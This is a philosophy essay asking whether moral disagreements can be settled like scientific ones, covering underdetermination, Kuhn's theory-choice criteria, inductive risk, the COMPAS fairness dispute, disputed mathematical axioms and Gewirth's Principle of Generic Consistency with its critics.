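The believer in the oracle has a daughter in pain. He and the doctor both want the pain to stop without the treatment ruining the girl's liver, so the doctor can appeal to something he already wants. If children whose parents follow the results of trials come to less harm than those whose parents follow the oracle, he has a reason to use the doctor's method even if he hasn't accepted her ultimate principle. The utilitarian can't argue this way with the aristocrat, because counting everyone's good equally would give the aristocrat less of what he wants.

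The believer could reply that a good past record proves nothing about his daughter, but he can hardly live by that reply. He plants his crops in the season when they grew last year, and he keeps poison away from his children because he has seen what it does. He relies on induction nearly everywhere and makes an exception for some questions, so his disagreement with the doctor is less fundamental than it looked. Perhaps nobody really occupies the lower scientific cell, whereas many people occupy the lower ethical one.

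However, people often can't see which method predicts better. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by the oracle for a time and found it as satisfactory as any other way he knew of managing his affairs. People lose little by using a bad method when a decision only needs to be made firmly, when nobody ever learns how the alternative would have turned out, or when they want something other than successful predictions. For example, a man who wants above all to believe what his scripture says about the age of the Earth loses nothing he cares about by ignoring the evidence from meteorites.

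In *Ethics—A Modest Science?*, Edel (1980) responds to the complaint that inquiry meets a "blank wall" when people differ over ultimate ends. He argues that much of morality concerns things people need whatever their ends are. Thomas Hobbes, for example, built a whole ethics on the need for peace and security. War would disrupt the aristocrat's plans as well as the utilitarian's, so both have a reason to follow rules that prevent it.

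This argument applies only where treating others well serves the aristocrat's interests. If his class can safely keep a weaker people in slavery, it may already have all the peace it needs. Even where he does benefit from treating others well, the benefit is not evidence that they matter, whereas a drug that works as a theory predicted does give some evidence that the theory is correct.

Edel also suggests that we can judge ultimate ends as we judge broad scientific theories, by how well they work over time. Ultimate ends organise people's desires and commitments, as theories organise knowledge, and people revise both when they prove unsatisfactory. But a warlike society might judge its code by the battles it won, and a pacifist one by the battles it avoided. They would need to agree on what counts as working before they could use history to decide between their codes. The doctor and the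 believer don't have this problem, because they both want the girl to get better.

### Checking the judge

The American philosopher Sarah McGrath raises a different difficulty, which is that we have no independent way to check whose moral judgement is reliable. We can test a weather forecaster by comparing her forecasts with the weather, and we don't need to know any meteorology to do so. If someone claims to be a good judge of right and wrong, we can compare her verdicts only with our own or other people's, and those may be what is in dispute.

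Held (1983), in *The Validity of Moral Theories*, argues that experience can test moral theories after all. Her test has three stages:

1. Someone works out what a moral theory implies about a particular act in particular circumstances.
2. That person then performs the act or refrains from it, or watches somebody else in that situation.
3. If the person then judges that the theory gave the wrong answer, this counts against the theory.

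This differs from a thought experiment like Harman's surgeon, which Held would call a test of whether our moral views fit together. She thinks a real situation can surprise us. In one of her examples, a person who believes in retribution expects to approve when a wrongdoer gets the punishment he deserves, but finds on seeing it that she does not. Ruth might therefore have to watch an execution to apply Held's test.

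One objection is that the test is circular, because the final judgement must rely on some moral theory. Held replies that scientific observations also depend on theory, and that nobody should demand more independence from a moral judgement than from an observation. The judgement needs only some independence from the theory being tested. She also allows people to discount a reaction they trace to nausea, drink or the pressure of popular opinion.

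Her reply deals with circularity better than with McGrath's problem. Ruth's reaction could well be independent of her theory of punishment, since it might contradict the theory. But suppose Daniel watches the execution beside her. Ruth comes away convinced that the prisoner got what he deserved, and Daniel comes away convinced that he has seen a murder. Both were sober, and both reactions are independent of the theories they brought with them. An onlooker could not tell from anything in the execution chamber which of them is the better judge.

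Collecting more reactions doesn't remove the difficulty. Steigleder reports Gewirth's argument that nobody can establish a supreme moral principle by generalising from particular moral judgements. We would first have to choose which judgements to generalise from, and any rule for choosing them would already contain a moral principle. If we leave out a slaveholder's judgements because he disregards the interests of slaves, we have assumed that those interests count.

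Defenders of ethics can answer that perception has no completely independent check either. We check our eyes by looking again, or with instruments we also have to look at. This is true, but perception includes many sources that could contradict each other. A blood test and a biopsy depend on different processes, and doctors who hope for opposite results can read both. The doctor and the believer can both see that the chicken is dead, whatever they think of trials and oracles. The more a moral dispute concerns an ultimate principle, the fewer shared checks of this kind its parties have. McGrath's point therefore describes a real difference between the fields that remains when we compare them at the same level.

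### How rare is dissent from scientific method?

The lower row of the table gives one dispute between a doctor and a believer and one between a utilitarian and an opponent, but the two kinds of dispute don't seem equally common. Few people reject the scientific method when something they care about depends on it. Someone who doubts what geologists say about the age of the Earth may still want the surgeon to use an anaesthetic that has passed clinical trials.

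Some people reject medical evidence even when a life is at stake. In 2008 a couple in Wisconsin prayed over their sick daughter instead of taking her to a doctor, and she died of untreated diabetes. Others refuse treatment without rejecting the evidence. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion often accept the surgeon's estimate of the danger. They refuse because they believe God forbids it, so they differ from the surgeon mainly about what they ought to do.

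Gewirth's defender can ask whether moral dissent also becomes rarer when the dissenter's own interests are at stake. A thief resents being robbed, and a slaveholder would object to being enslaved. But the thief may simply dislike losing his property, and the slaveholder may think that slavery is wrong for people like him and right for others. Resentment alone doesn't commit anyone to the principle that an act is right only if the person who does it could accept having it done to them, so Gewirth would need a further argument to show that the thief and the slaveholder must accept it.

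The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought moral philosophers might still come to agree as scientists have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time, and thought religion had held it back, as it once held back the sciences. If so, it might be fairer to compare ethics today with physics before the scientific revolution. This is a reason not to declare moral inquiry a failure, but it isn't evidence that it will succeed.

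Ethical disagreement would remain even if we applied a standard of correctness to both fields and compared only people who reason well, which might also seem fairer. That standard would exclude astrologers and careless moralists, but utilitarians and followers of Immanuel Kant, for example, would still disagree about what makes an act right.

Philosophers of science disagree about fundamentals too. Strawson and Reichenbach gave incompatible accounts of why anyone should rely on induction, and neither persuaded everyone. But both accepted induction, so they could have read the same drug trial and decided against taking the painkiller it tested. A utilitarian and a Kantian also agree about many everyday cases, but their disagreement about ultimate principles can change what they would do. If a lie would spare a dying patient some misery and do no other harm, the utilitarian has a reason to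 tell it, while a strict Kantian would tell her the truth.

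## Are technical disagreements settled by evidence alone?

Even after a good trial, two doctors who disagree about a painkiller have to assume that nobody mixed up the pills, and decide how sure they must be before they take the drug off the market. If evidence alone doesn't settle such matters, technical disagreements may be more like value disagreements than they seem.

### Which belief should give way?

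The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. A physicist who predicts the result of an experiment also relies on assumptions about her instruments and about what else might affect the result. If the prediction fails, she can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one set of beliefs.

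By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They could have given up the theory, but the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury, whose orbit was turning about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory allowed. He again proposed unseen matter, perhaps another planet, near the sun. Some astronomers claimed to have seen this planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it, so this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

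No astronomer in 1860 could have deduced from the orbits of Uranus and Mercury alone that the first required a new planet and the second a new theory. But astronomers could test each proposal in other ways. Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, should have been visible during eclipses. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by a specific amount, which astronomers measured in 1919.

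Physicists now face a similar choice about galaxies, which rotate too fast for the matter we can see in them. Most physicists explain this with dark matter, while a minority would change the laws of motion or gravity. In *Intuition and Observation*, the mathematician Avner Ash and the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane point out that the two sides still agree about the observations, and they think this agreement is what makes science work.

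The philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics. He thought that experience tests our beliefs as a whole, and that we could keep any one of them if we changed enough of the others. A follower of Le Verrier could have kept believing in Vulcan by supposing that it was transparent. Astronomers would have found this unreasonable, but it wouldn't have contradicted any observation. Duhem said that scientists rely on "good sense" to reject such moves.

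### Kuhn's five criteria

The American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn tried to describe what scientists look for when the evidence leaves them a choice. In a 1973 lecture, he listed five criteria for a good theory:

- **Accuracy:** what the theory implies agrees with existing observations and experiments.
- **Consistency:** the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
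- **Scope:** it explains more than it was designed to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to things that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads scientists to new discoveries.

Two scientists can accept all five criteria and still choose different theories. When Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth goes round the sun, his system was about as accurate as Ptolemy's, which had the sun going round the Earth. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time, which held that stones fall because they move towards the centre of the universe. Copernicus had a simpler explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards (the Earth overtakes them), but his system took just as much work to use. Astronomers therefore had reason to choose differently, depending on whether they cared more about consistency or this kind of simplicity.

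Kuhn called his criteria values because they guide a choice without dictating it. According to *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, he thought that individual scientists' choices depend partly on subjective factors, and that only the outcome of the group's work is fully rational. He also thought these differences among scientists were useful, because if every astronomer had waited until the new system was clearly better, nobody would have improved it.

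The dispute between Ruth and Daniel is similar, since they may both care about saving lives and avoiding deliberate killing but weigh them differently. However, the astronomers' different weights stopped mattering. Johannes Kepler made the sun-centred system much more accurate by giving the planets elliptical orbits, and Newton's physics explained how stones fall on a moving Earth. By 1700 an astronomer had good reason to prefer the sun-centred system whichever of Kuhn's criteria she cared about most. By contrast, if criminologists proved that executions deter murder, Ruth's position would look better on saving lives, but executions would still be deliberate killings.

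Nothing guarantees that one theory will eventually be the best by every standard. Physicists use the same equations of quantum mechanics but disagree about what kind of world they describe. Ash and Clarke-Doane cite an informal poll at a workshop of experts, in which thirteen chose the "Copenhagen" interpretation, eight "many worlds", and nine others, while eighteen chose none or were undecided. Some interpretations predict different experimental results, so experiments could rule them out. If others always predict the same results, physicists may have to choose between them on grounds such as simplicity, and they may never agree.

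### How sure is sure enough?

Kuhn's values are epistemic, which means that scientists use them as guides to truth or knowledge. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists need moral values as well. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasons as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
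3. So scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is partly a moral question.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

We should want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called inductive risk.

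A simple calculation shows how it can divide people who agree on the evidence. Suppose a regulator must either release a product or withhold it, and the probability that it is harmful is *p*. Withholding a safe product costs *a*, releasing a harmful one costs *b*, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected cost of withholding the product is (1 − *p*)*a*, because withholding is a mistake only if the product is safe. The expected cost of releasing it is *pb*. So the regulator should withhold it if

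*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, or equivalently, *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose a trial leads two regulators to agree on a 5% probability that a drug is harmful. One thinks releasing a harmful drug would be ten times as bad as withholding a safe one. The highest probability of harm she would accept is therefore 1/11, or about 9.1%, so she releases the drug. The other thinks it would be a hundred times as bad, which lowers his limit to 1/101, or about 1%, so he withholds it. The same reasoning could apply to approving a bridge or an AI model.

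The rule itself involves value judgements. It assumes that we can measure the harm to some patients and the benefit to others on one scale, and that we should minimise expected net harm. Someone who thinks patients have a right not to face certain risks without their consent might reject the rule.

Rudner's argument doesn't make values a kind of evidence. The second regulator would be making a mistake if he raised his estimate from 5% to 20% because he dislikes the manufacturer. He may demand more evidence because an error would be terrible, but the severity of the consequences doesn't make the drug more likely to be harmful.

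The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that the probability of harm is 5% and leave regulators to decide what to do. Jeffrey thought that a doctor can give a child a polio vaccine without accepting as certain that it is safe, as long as she thinks this probable enough for the decision at hand. Scientists also can't choose one threshold that suits every use of a finding. A doctor deciding whether to inject children and a laboratory deciding whether to inject monkeys may use the same research but need different levels of confidence.

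Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so she still has to decide whether she has enough evidence for it. But people can be more or less confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about how confident they should be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, if a ministry wants every risk labelled "low", "medium" or "high", an adviser whose estimate falls between two labels has to choose which mistake to risk.

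The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists can't keep values out of their reasoning about evidence. She replies to Jeffrey that scientists face inductive risk long before they have a probability to report, an argument Dung summarizes in *Values in science and AI alignment research*. They choose methods, classify data and interpret results, and each choice can make a false alarm or a missed danger more likely. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who later examined the same slides of the rats' livers disagreed about how many showed cancer. Dioxin will look more dangerous if a pathologist counts borderline slides as cancer than if she doesn't.

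Scientists could try to avoid the choice by reporting that the probability of harm is 12% if borderline slides count as cancer and 3% if they don't. The first regulator, whose threshold is 9.1%, would withhold the product at 12% and release it at 3%, but she would at least know what her decision depended on. According to Dung, philosophers disagree about whether scientists can generally work this way. A study with twenty such choices and two options for each would have more than a million combinations, so somebody would have to decide which to leave out.

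Jeffrey is right that a drug's probability of causing harm doesn't depend on how much anyone would mind the harm, but Douglas is also right that scientists often can't estimate that probability without making choices that favour one kind of error. More evidence can make those choices matter less. A clearer test might identify which borderline slides show cancer, and if better trials lowered the estimated probability of harm to one in ten thousand, both regulators would release the drug.

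### The COMPAS dispute

Some disputes look technical even though more data of the same kind would not resolve them. COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, disagreed, though both used the same data from Broward County, Florida.

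ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended. Among those who did not, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who did, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low risk. Northpointe grouped defendants by rating instead, and found that black and white defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

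Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both could be right. Her result uses four quantities for each group:

- ***p***, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but were rated high risk, out of all who don't reoffend.
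- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but were rated low risk, out of all who reoffend.

These must satisfy the equation

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose predictions of reoffending have a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of group A reoffend and 30% of group B do.

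| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated high risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In group A, the 300 reoffenders rated high risk must make up 60% of everyone with that rating, so another 200 people rated high risk don't reoffend. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 people in the group who don't reoffend. The same calculation for group B gives 120 out of 700, or about 17%. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a high-risk rating that meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

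If we made the error rates equal instead, a high-risk rating would be a stronger sign of reoffending in group A than in group B. With a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, about 78% of the people rated high risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B. When the base rates differ, only a tool that never wrongly rated anyone high risk could avoid this conflict.

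ProPublica's supporters can argue that someone who won't reoffend should not face a greater risk of harsh treatment because of his group. Northpointe's supporters can argue that a judge should be able to treat a high-risk rating the same way whoever receives it. Both sides appeal to equal treatment, but they disagree about what has to be equal. With another million scores, we could estimate the quantities in the equation more precisely, but we still wouldn't know which of them fairness requires us to equalise. Chouldechova says that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

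Other facts could still change people's minds. For example, records include only those who were caught reoffending, so if the police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference between the base rates may come from policing. How courts use the scores also matters. Chouldechova notes that some courts use them to decide who needs help to avoid reoffending, in which case a high-risk rating may benefit the person who gets it.

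Inductive risk also affects the choice of cutoff. ProPublica used a cutoff of four, while some critics preferred seven. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than fifteen times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk. Under the rule for releasing a product, a ratio of 2.6 would mean rating people high risk if their chance of reoffending was above 28%, while a ratio of fifteen would lower that threshold to about 6%. Someone with a 20% chance of reoffending would be rated high risk only under the lower threshold.

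### Disagreement without experiments or morals

The COMPAS dispute may be hard to settle because it includes a moral question. Mathematics has no moral content and no experiments of the usual kind, so it can help show whether moral content is what makes a dispute hard to settle. Mathematicians prove theorems from unproved axioms. In Gewirth's terms, they can agree on intermediate principles while disagreeing about ultimate ones.

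One disputed axiom is the Axiom of Choice, according to which it is possible to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even an infinite one, whether or not anyone can state a rule for doing so. The axiom supports many useful theorems, but it also implies that a solid ball can be divided into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Some people see this as a reason to reject the axiom, and others as a reason to distrust their intuitions about volume.

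Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, argues that mathematical reasoning is much like moral reasoning. In both, people compare general principles with judgements about cases and adjust both. He points out that mathematicians have disputed even basic principles. Hermann Weyl rejected one on which standard calculus depends, and Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every natural number is followed by another.

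Most mathematicians accept these principles or simply use them. In *Rosenberg on intractable moral disagreement*, a discussion on Leiter Reports, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg said that mathematicians agree on a vast number of results and that ethics has nothing comparable. Clarke-Doane replied that few mathematicians have a serious view on whether the axioms are true, so we should ask what proportion of those few disagree. This is a fair way to measure disagreement about axioms, but an important difference remains. Mathematicians can work together for years without asking whether their axioms are true, while a court sentencing a murderer can't put off deciding whether to execute him.

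Ash and Clarke-Doane think the main difference between science and mathematics is that scientists share their observations, while people who argue about axioms often don't share their intuitions. They consider the objection that this compares ordinary scientists with specialists in the foundations of mathematics, but reply that even physicists who disagree about the foundations of quantum mechanics agree on the experimental record. If they are right, people can lack shared data in disagreements that aren't about morality too.

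Jonas (2019) argues in *Mathematical and moral disagreement* that disagreement is still less of a problem for mathematics. She considers the Continuum Hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms, if consistent, can neither disprove nor prove it. Some mathematicians, called pluralists, think there are many universes of sets and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others. They compare the dispute to one about parallel lines, which behave differently in flat and curved geometries. Mathematicians study both geometries without asking which is the true one. So if pluralism is right, two people who seem to disagree about an axiom may both be right, each about a different kind of set.

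Moral realists can't explain moral disagreement by saying that each side is right according to its own system. Suppose the death penalty is right according to one system of morality and wrong according to another. We would still have to decide whether to execute the prisoner, and we can't both do it and not do it. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, agrees that practical questions need a single answer in a way that mathematical ones do not. He explains this by arguing that questions about what to do are not questions of fact at all, which moral realists would reject.

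Pluralism is controversial. According to *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026), the philosopher Peter Koellner allows it only at the limits of mathematics, perhaps including the Continuum Hypothesis, and rejects a leading argument for extending it to arithmetic. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) treats disputes about axioms and rules of logic as plausible cases of deep disagreement, in which each side can defend its basic principles only by relying on others that the opponent doesn't share.

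### A difference of kind or degree?

Quine thought that observations, theories, mathematics and logic differ "only in degree and not in kind". But in a 1978 essay, he called ethics methodologically infirm compared with science, because moral theories can't be checked against observation in the same way.

Science and ethics seem to differ in degree as fields. Scientists need judgement to choose between theories and values to decide how much evidence is enough, and people who argue about ethics often need facts. But some questions within these fields differ in kind. A better trial can help to show how likely a drug is to cause harm. How bad that harm would be compared with the harm of leaving other patients untreated is also partly a factual question, since regulators can find out how many people would suffer and how much. Once they know this, though, another trial won't settle how much one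 patient's suffering should count against another's.

The remaining question may still have an answer. People can settle a disagreement by argument as well as by evidence. The proof about COMPAS, for example, showed that the two sides' demands were incompatible without anyone having to collect more data. To settle by argument which demand was fairer, the two sides would need an argument for a moral principle that both had reason to accept.

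## Can an ultimate moral principle be proved by reason?

The thief and the slaveholder both object when other people harm them, but this alone doesn't commit them to thinking that it is wrong to harm others. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts himself unless he accepts that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being. If he was right, we could refute the thief without relying on any moral view that the thief doesn't share.

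### From a burglary to a principle

Gewirth's argument is in the first person, because each step is something that an agent supposedly has to accept about himself. Suppose the thief breaks into a house (X) to get the silver (E). On Gewirth's account, he has to accept the following:

1. I do X for purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve E or any other purpose, so they are necessary goods.
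4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, so I have rights to them.
6. I have these rights because I am an agent.
7. So all agents have these rights.

Gewirth called the resulting moral principle the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC). It requires every agent to respect these rights in the people his actions affect, as well as in himself. The woman who owns the silver is an agent, so the thief violates the PGC by robbing her.

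"Good" in step 2 means only that the thief thinks E is worth getting. A man who pours another drink knowing it will damage his health also thinks the drink good in this sense. Freedom means controlling what one does by informed and unforced choice, so kidnapping, fraud or addiction can take it away. Well-being means having the abilities and resources that people need to succeed in their purposes generally. A mountaineer needs ropes and a chess player doesn't, but both need food and reasonable health to achieve much.

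The thief could give up the silver, but he needs freedom and well-being to pursue anything. Gewirth argues that he therefore can't accept that other people may take them away, as he would if he denied having rights to them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these rights include a right to help. If somebody can't secure freedom and well-being by her own efforts, others must help her when they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves.

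### What an agent must accept

Gewirth called his approach the dialectically necessary method. Capps and Pattinson explain in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism* that an argument is dialectical if it starts from someone's claims and works out what follows. It is dialectically necessary if it starts only from claims that every agent must make. We might persuade the thief to return the silver by appealing to his belief in loyalty to neighbours, but he could drop that belief. But he can't coherently deny that he acts for purposes, because he would have some purpose in denying it.

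The method is meant to show that every agent must accept that agents have rights. This doesn't directly show that they do have rights, because people sometimes have to accept things that may be false. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella has to assume that she could do either, but it doesn't follow that she could. Gewirth thought the difference didn't matter in practice. He argued that a person rationally ought to do whatever he logically must accept that he ought to do.

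This is also how Gewirth tried to get around Hume's point about "is" and "ought". His argument for rights starts from the agent's own judgement that his purpose is good, which is already an evaluation, rather than from the fact that people act.

A disagreement could be decidable even without the proof a moral realist might want that agents really have these rights. If everyone who reasons well has to accept the PGC because of the arguments for it, two such people can't go on disagreeing about it.

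### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Step 5 is the first that many critics reject. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre did not dispute Gewirth's claim that agents need freedom and well-being, but denied that they must therefore claim rights to them. If I have a right to something, other people ought not to stop me having it, but that doesn't follow if I merely need it. MacIntyre added that anyone who claims a right because of some characteristic must grant the same right to everyone who shares it, while people who need or want things make no such commitment. So if Gewirth isn't justified in introducing rights at step 5, he can't extend them to everyone at step 7.

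MacIntyre also thought that claiming a right makes sense only where a society has established the relevant rules, and many societies have not. He compared claiming a right without such rules to presenting a cheque in a society without money. Gewirth replied in *Rights and Virtues* (1984) and again in *A Brief Rejoinder* (1985), where he argued that agents base these claims on what they need in order to act. People in every society, not only modern individualist ones, want to achieve their purposes. This answers the cheque comparison well. If claiming a right means only holding that others ought not to interfere, people can do it wherever they make demands on one another. But his reply doesn't show that needing something commits anyone to making the demand.

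The British philosopher R. M. Hare objected that other people don't acquire an obligation to respect my freedom just because I want them to. Brown's obituary *Alan Gewirth* reports Gewirth's reply that step 5 concerns only what the agent himself must hold. The police may ignore the thief's claim to freedom, but he still has to make it. Brown thinks this part of the argument succeeds. Gewirth's reply answers Hare's objection as Brown states it, but it assumes that the thief has to think the police ought to leave him alone, when he might think only that he had better not let them catch him.

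Kai Nielsen raised a similar objection about the word "must", according to *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* by Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher and longtime defender of Gewirth. Nielsen accused Gewirth of confusing a "must" that implies nothing about what anyone ought to do with one that does. "I must have air", for example, can mean only that I will die without it. Beyleveld replies that an agent has to be opposed to interference with his freedom and well-being. He argues that the only judgement about interference that requires this opposition is that the agent has a right against it. An agent who refused to make that judgement would therefore have an attitude that didn't fit his beliefs.

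However, people can oppose something without thinking that anyone ought not to do it. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that will hold only one of them. Each will fight for it to survive, but neither has to think that the other ought to let go. Hobbes thought everyone would be in a similar position without a government. Likewise, the thief can run from the police while thinking that they do nothing wrong by chasing him.

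White, in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, restates Gewirth's argument for readers without a background in philosophy and tries to block this response. He asks whether you may resist somebody who tries to stop you breathing. He thinks you must say yes, and that you must then deny that the attacker has a right to do it, because otherwise it would be wrong for you to resist. But in a boxing match each boxer may throw punches and block the other's, so permission to resist doesn't imply that the other person ought not to try. A defender of Gewirth can answer that a boxer can give up boxing, whereas nobody can give up freedom and well-being and continue to act. This is true, but the sailors can't do without the plank either. The need for freedom explains why agents will fight to keep it, but Gewirth hasn't shown that they must also claim a right to it.

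### From my rights to everyone's

Suppose the thief does claim a right to freedom and well-being. He might still try to keep it for himself by saying that he has it because he is unusually clever, just as the aristocrat might say that he has it because of his noble birth. Gewirth's answer, which he called the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency, goes as follows:

1. The thief must claim the right simply as an agent, whatever else is true of him.
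2. If he had the right only because he was clever, he would not have it if he were stupid.
3. But he would still be an agent if he were stupid, so he would still have to claim it.
4. So he can't hold that he has the right only because he is clever.

The same reasoning applies to noble birth, skin colour or anything else that some agents lack. It is a strong reply to people who claim a right and then restrict it to their own class.

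Many critics think the thief has another way out. Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, distinguishes two ways of extending what one agent has to accept to all agents. The first is that if the thief must hold that he ought to defend his own freedom, every other agent must hold the same about hers, which almost nobody disputes. The second is that the thief must respect other agents' freedom as well as his own. Gewirth needs this second conclusion, which Beyleveld admits is "highly contested". A chess player has a reason to try to win, but that doesn't give her opponent a reason to help her. Similarly, the woman's need for security gives her a reason to lock her door, but it isn't obvious that it gives the thief a reason to stay out.

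The British philosopher Bernard Williams made an influential objection of this kind. Kramer (1999), in *Reason Without Reasons*, renewed the attack after studying Beyleveld's replies to earlier critics. Kramer points out that a prudential reason, one that comes from a person's own interests or preferences, may or may not also be a moral reason. A generous person's preferences include other people's good, but Gewirth's argument has to work for the thief as well, so Gewirth can't assume that an agent's reasons are more than prudential.

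Beyleveld replies that these critics mistake the source of the agent's commitment. On his account, an agent's needs determine which rights she must claim, but the reason she must claim them is that she would otherwise misunderstand what it is to be an agent. Her claim therefore rests on her being an agent, as other people are too, and not on the freedom at stake being her own. Critics object that she reasons as the particular person she is. Beyleveld answers that she couldn't be that person without being an agent, so she must regard her agency as the ground of her claim.

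This doesn't follow. A man's mother has to be a mother to be his mother, but he may love her because she is *his* mother, without loving all mothers. In the same way, the thief may care about his freedom because it is his.

Beyleveld also has an argument that doesn't depend on this point. An agent can keep her freedom only if other people don't interfere with it, so she must hold that they ought not to interfere. But she can't sensibly demand something that another agent could accept only by denying that he is an agent. She must therefore limit her demands to those that are compatible with the demands he must make for himself.

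If agents must make demands on each other, this is a good reason for them to make reciprocal ones. A thief who tells the police that they ought to respect his freedom is offering them a reason, and he'll find it hard to explain why he has no similar reason to respect anyone else's. But the sailor fighting for the plank makes no demand. Gewirth therefore faces a dilemma about what it means to claim a right. If it means only being determined to keep one's freedom, every agent may have to claim one, but that doesn't commit them to respecting other people's freedom. If it means holding that other people have a reason not to interfere, fairness between agents may well follow, but it seems possible to act without making such a claim.

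### The current state of the debate

Gewirth's defenders and critics still disagree about whether the proof works. In his obituary of Gewirth, Brown accepts that agents must claim rights for themselves but says "the jury is still out" on whether they must grant them to others. White says Gewirth's work attracted much attention between 1978 and 2000 and very little since. He blames the decline partly on misreadings by well-known philosophers, including MacIntyre and Williams. In *The future possibility of bioethics, biolaw and the rule of law*, Beyleveld and Brownsword (2025) still defend the PGC as binding on every agent, though they think people can move towards its ideals only in small steps.

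Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated a version of the proof into formal logic and used software to confirm that the conclusion follows from their premises and that the premises don't contradict each other. However, they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. The most important is, roughly, that if something is possible and an agent necessarily regards it as good, then it ought to come about. They call this "the weakest implicit premise we could come up with so far".

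Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this as an instrumental obligation from the agent's point of view. But the "ought" in their formulas isn't relative to any agent. So the added premise lets them infer what ought to happen from what the thief necessarily regards as good for himself, without asking who has a reason to bring it about. MacIntyre and Kramer would reject this inference. The computer check rules out a mistake in the formal reasoning, but critics can still reject the premise.

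Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, acknowledges "widespread scepticism" about the full proof and offers a more modest argument. It uses only the least controversial part of Gewirth's reasoning, that agents have reason to protect their own freedom and well-being, and the premise, found in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. Beyleveld argues that nobody can sincerely grant people equal rights while denying them what they need to exercise any right, so governments that accept the declaration must also accept the PGC. Capps and Pattinson would call this argument dialectically contingent. It could settle a dispute between two supporters of human rights, but the aristocrat would reject the premise.

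### Why care about being an agent?

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard also tries to derive morality from what it is to act. She argues that people can't act without treating some things as reasons, and that they find those reasons in how they see themselves, for instance as a parent or a teacher. To take such reasons seriously, she argues, they have to value their own humanity, because their humanity is why they need reasons and can act on them. Gewirth extends a claim about rights from one agent to all agents, whereas Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so nobody can treat their own humanity as a source of reasons and deny that other people's is one too. Philosophers call her view constitutivism because it bases moral requirements on what is constitutive of action, meaning what makes something an action.

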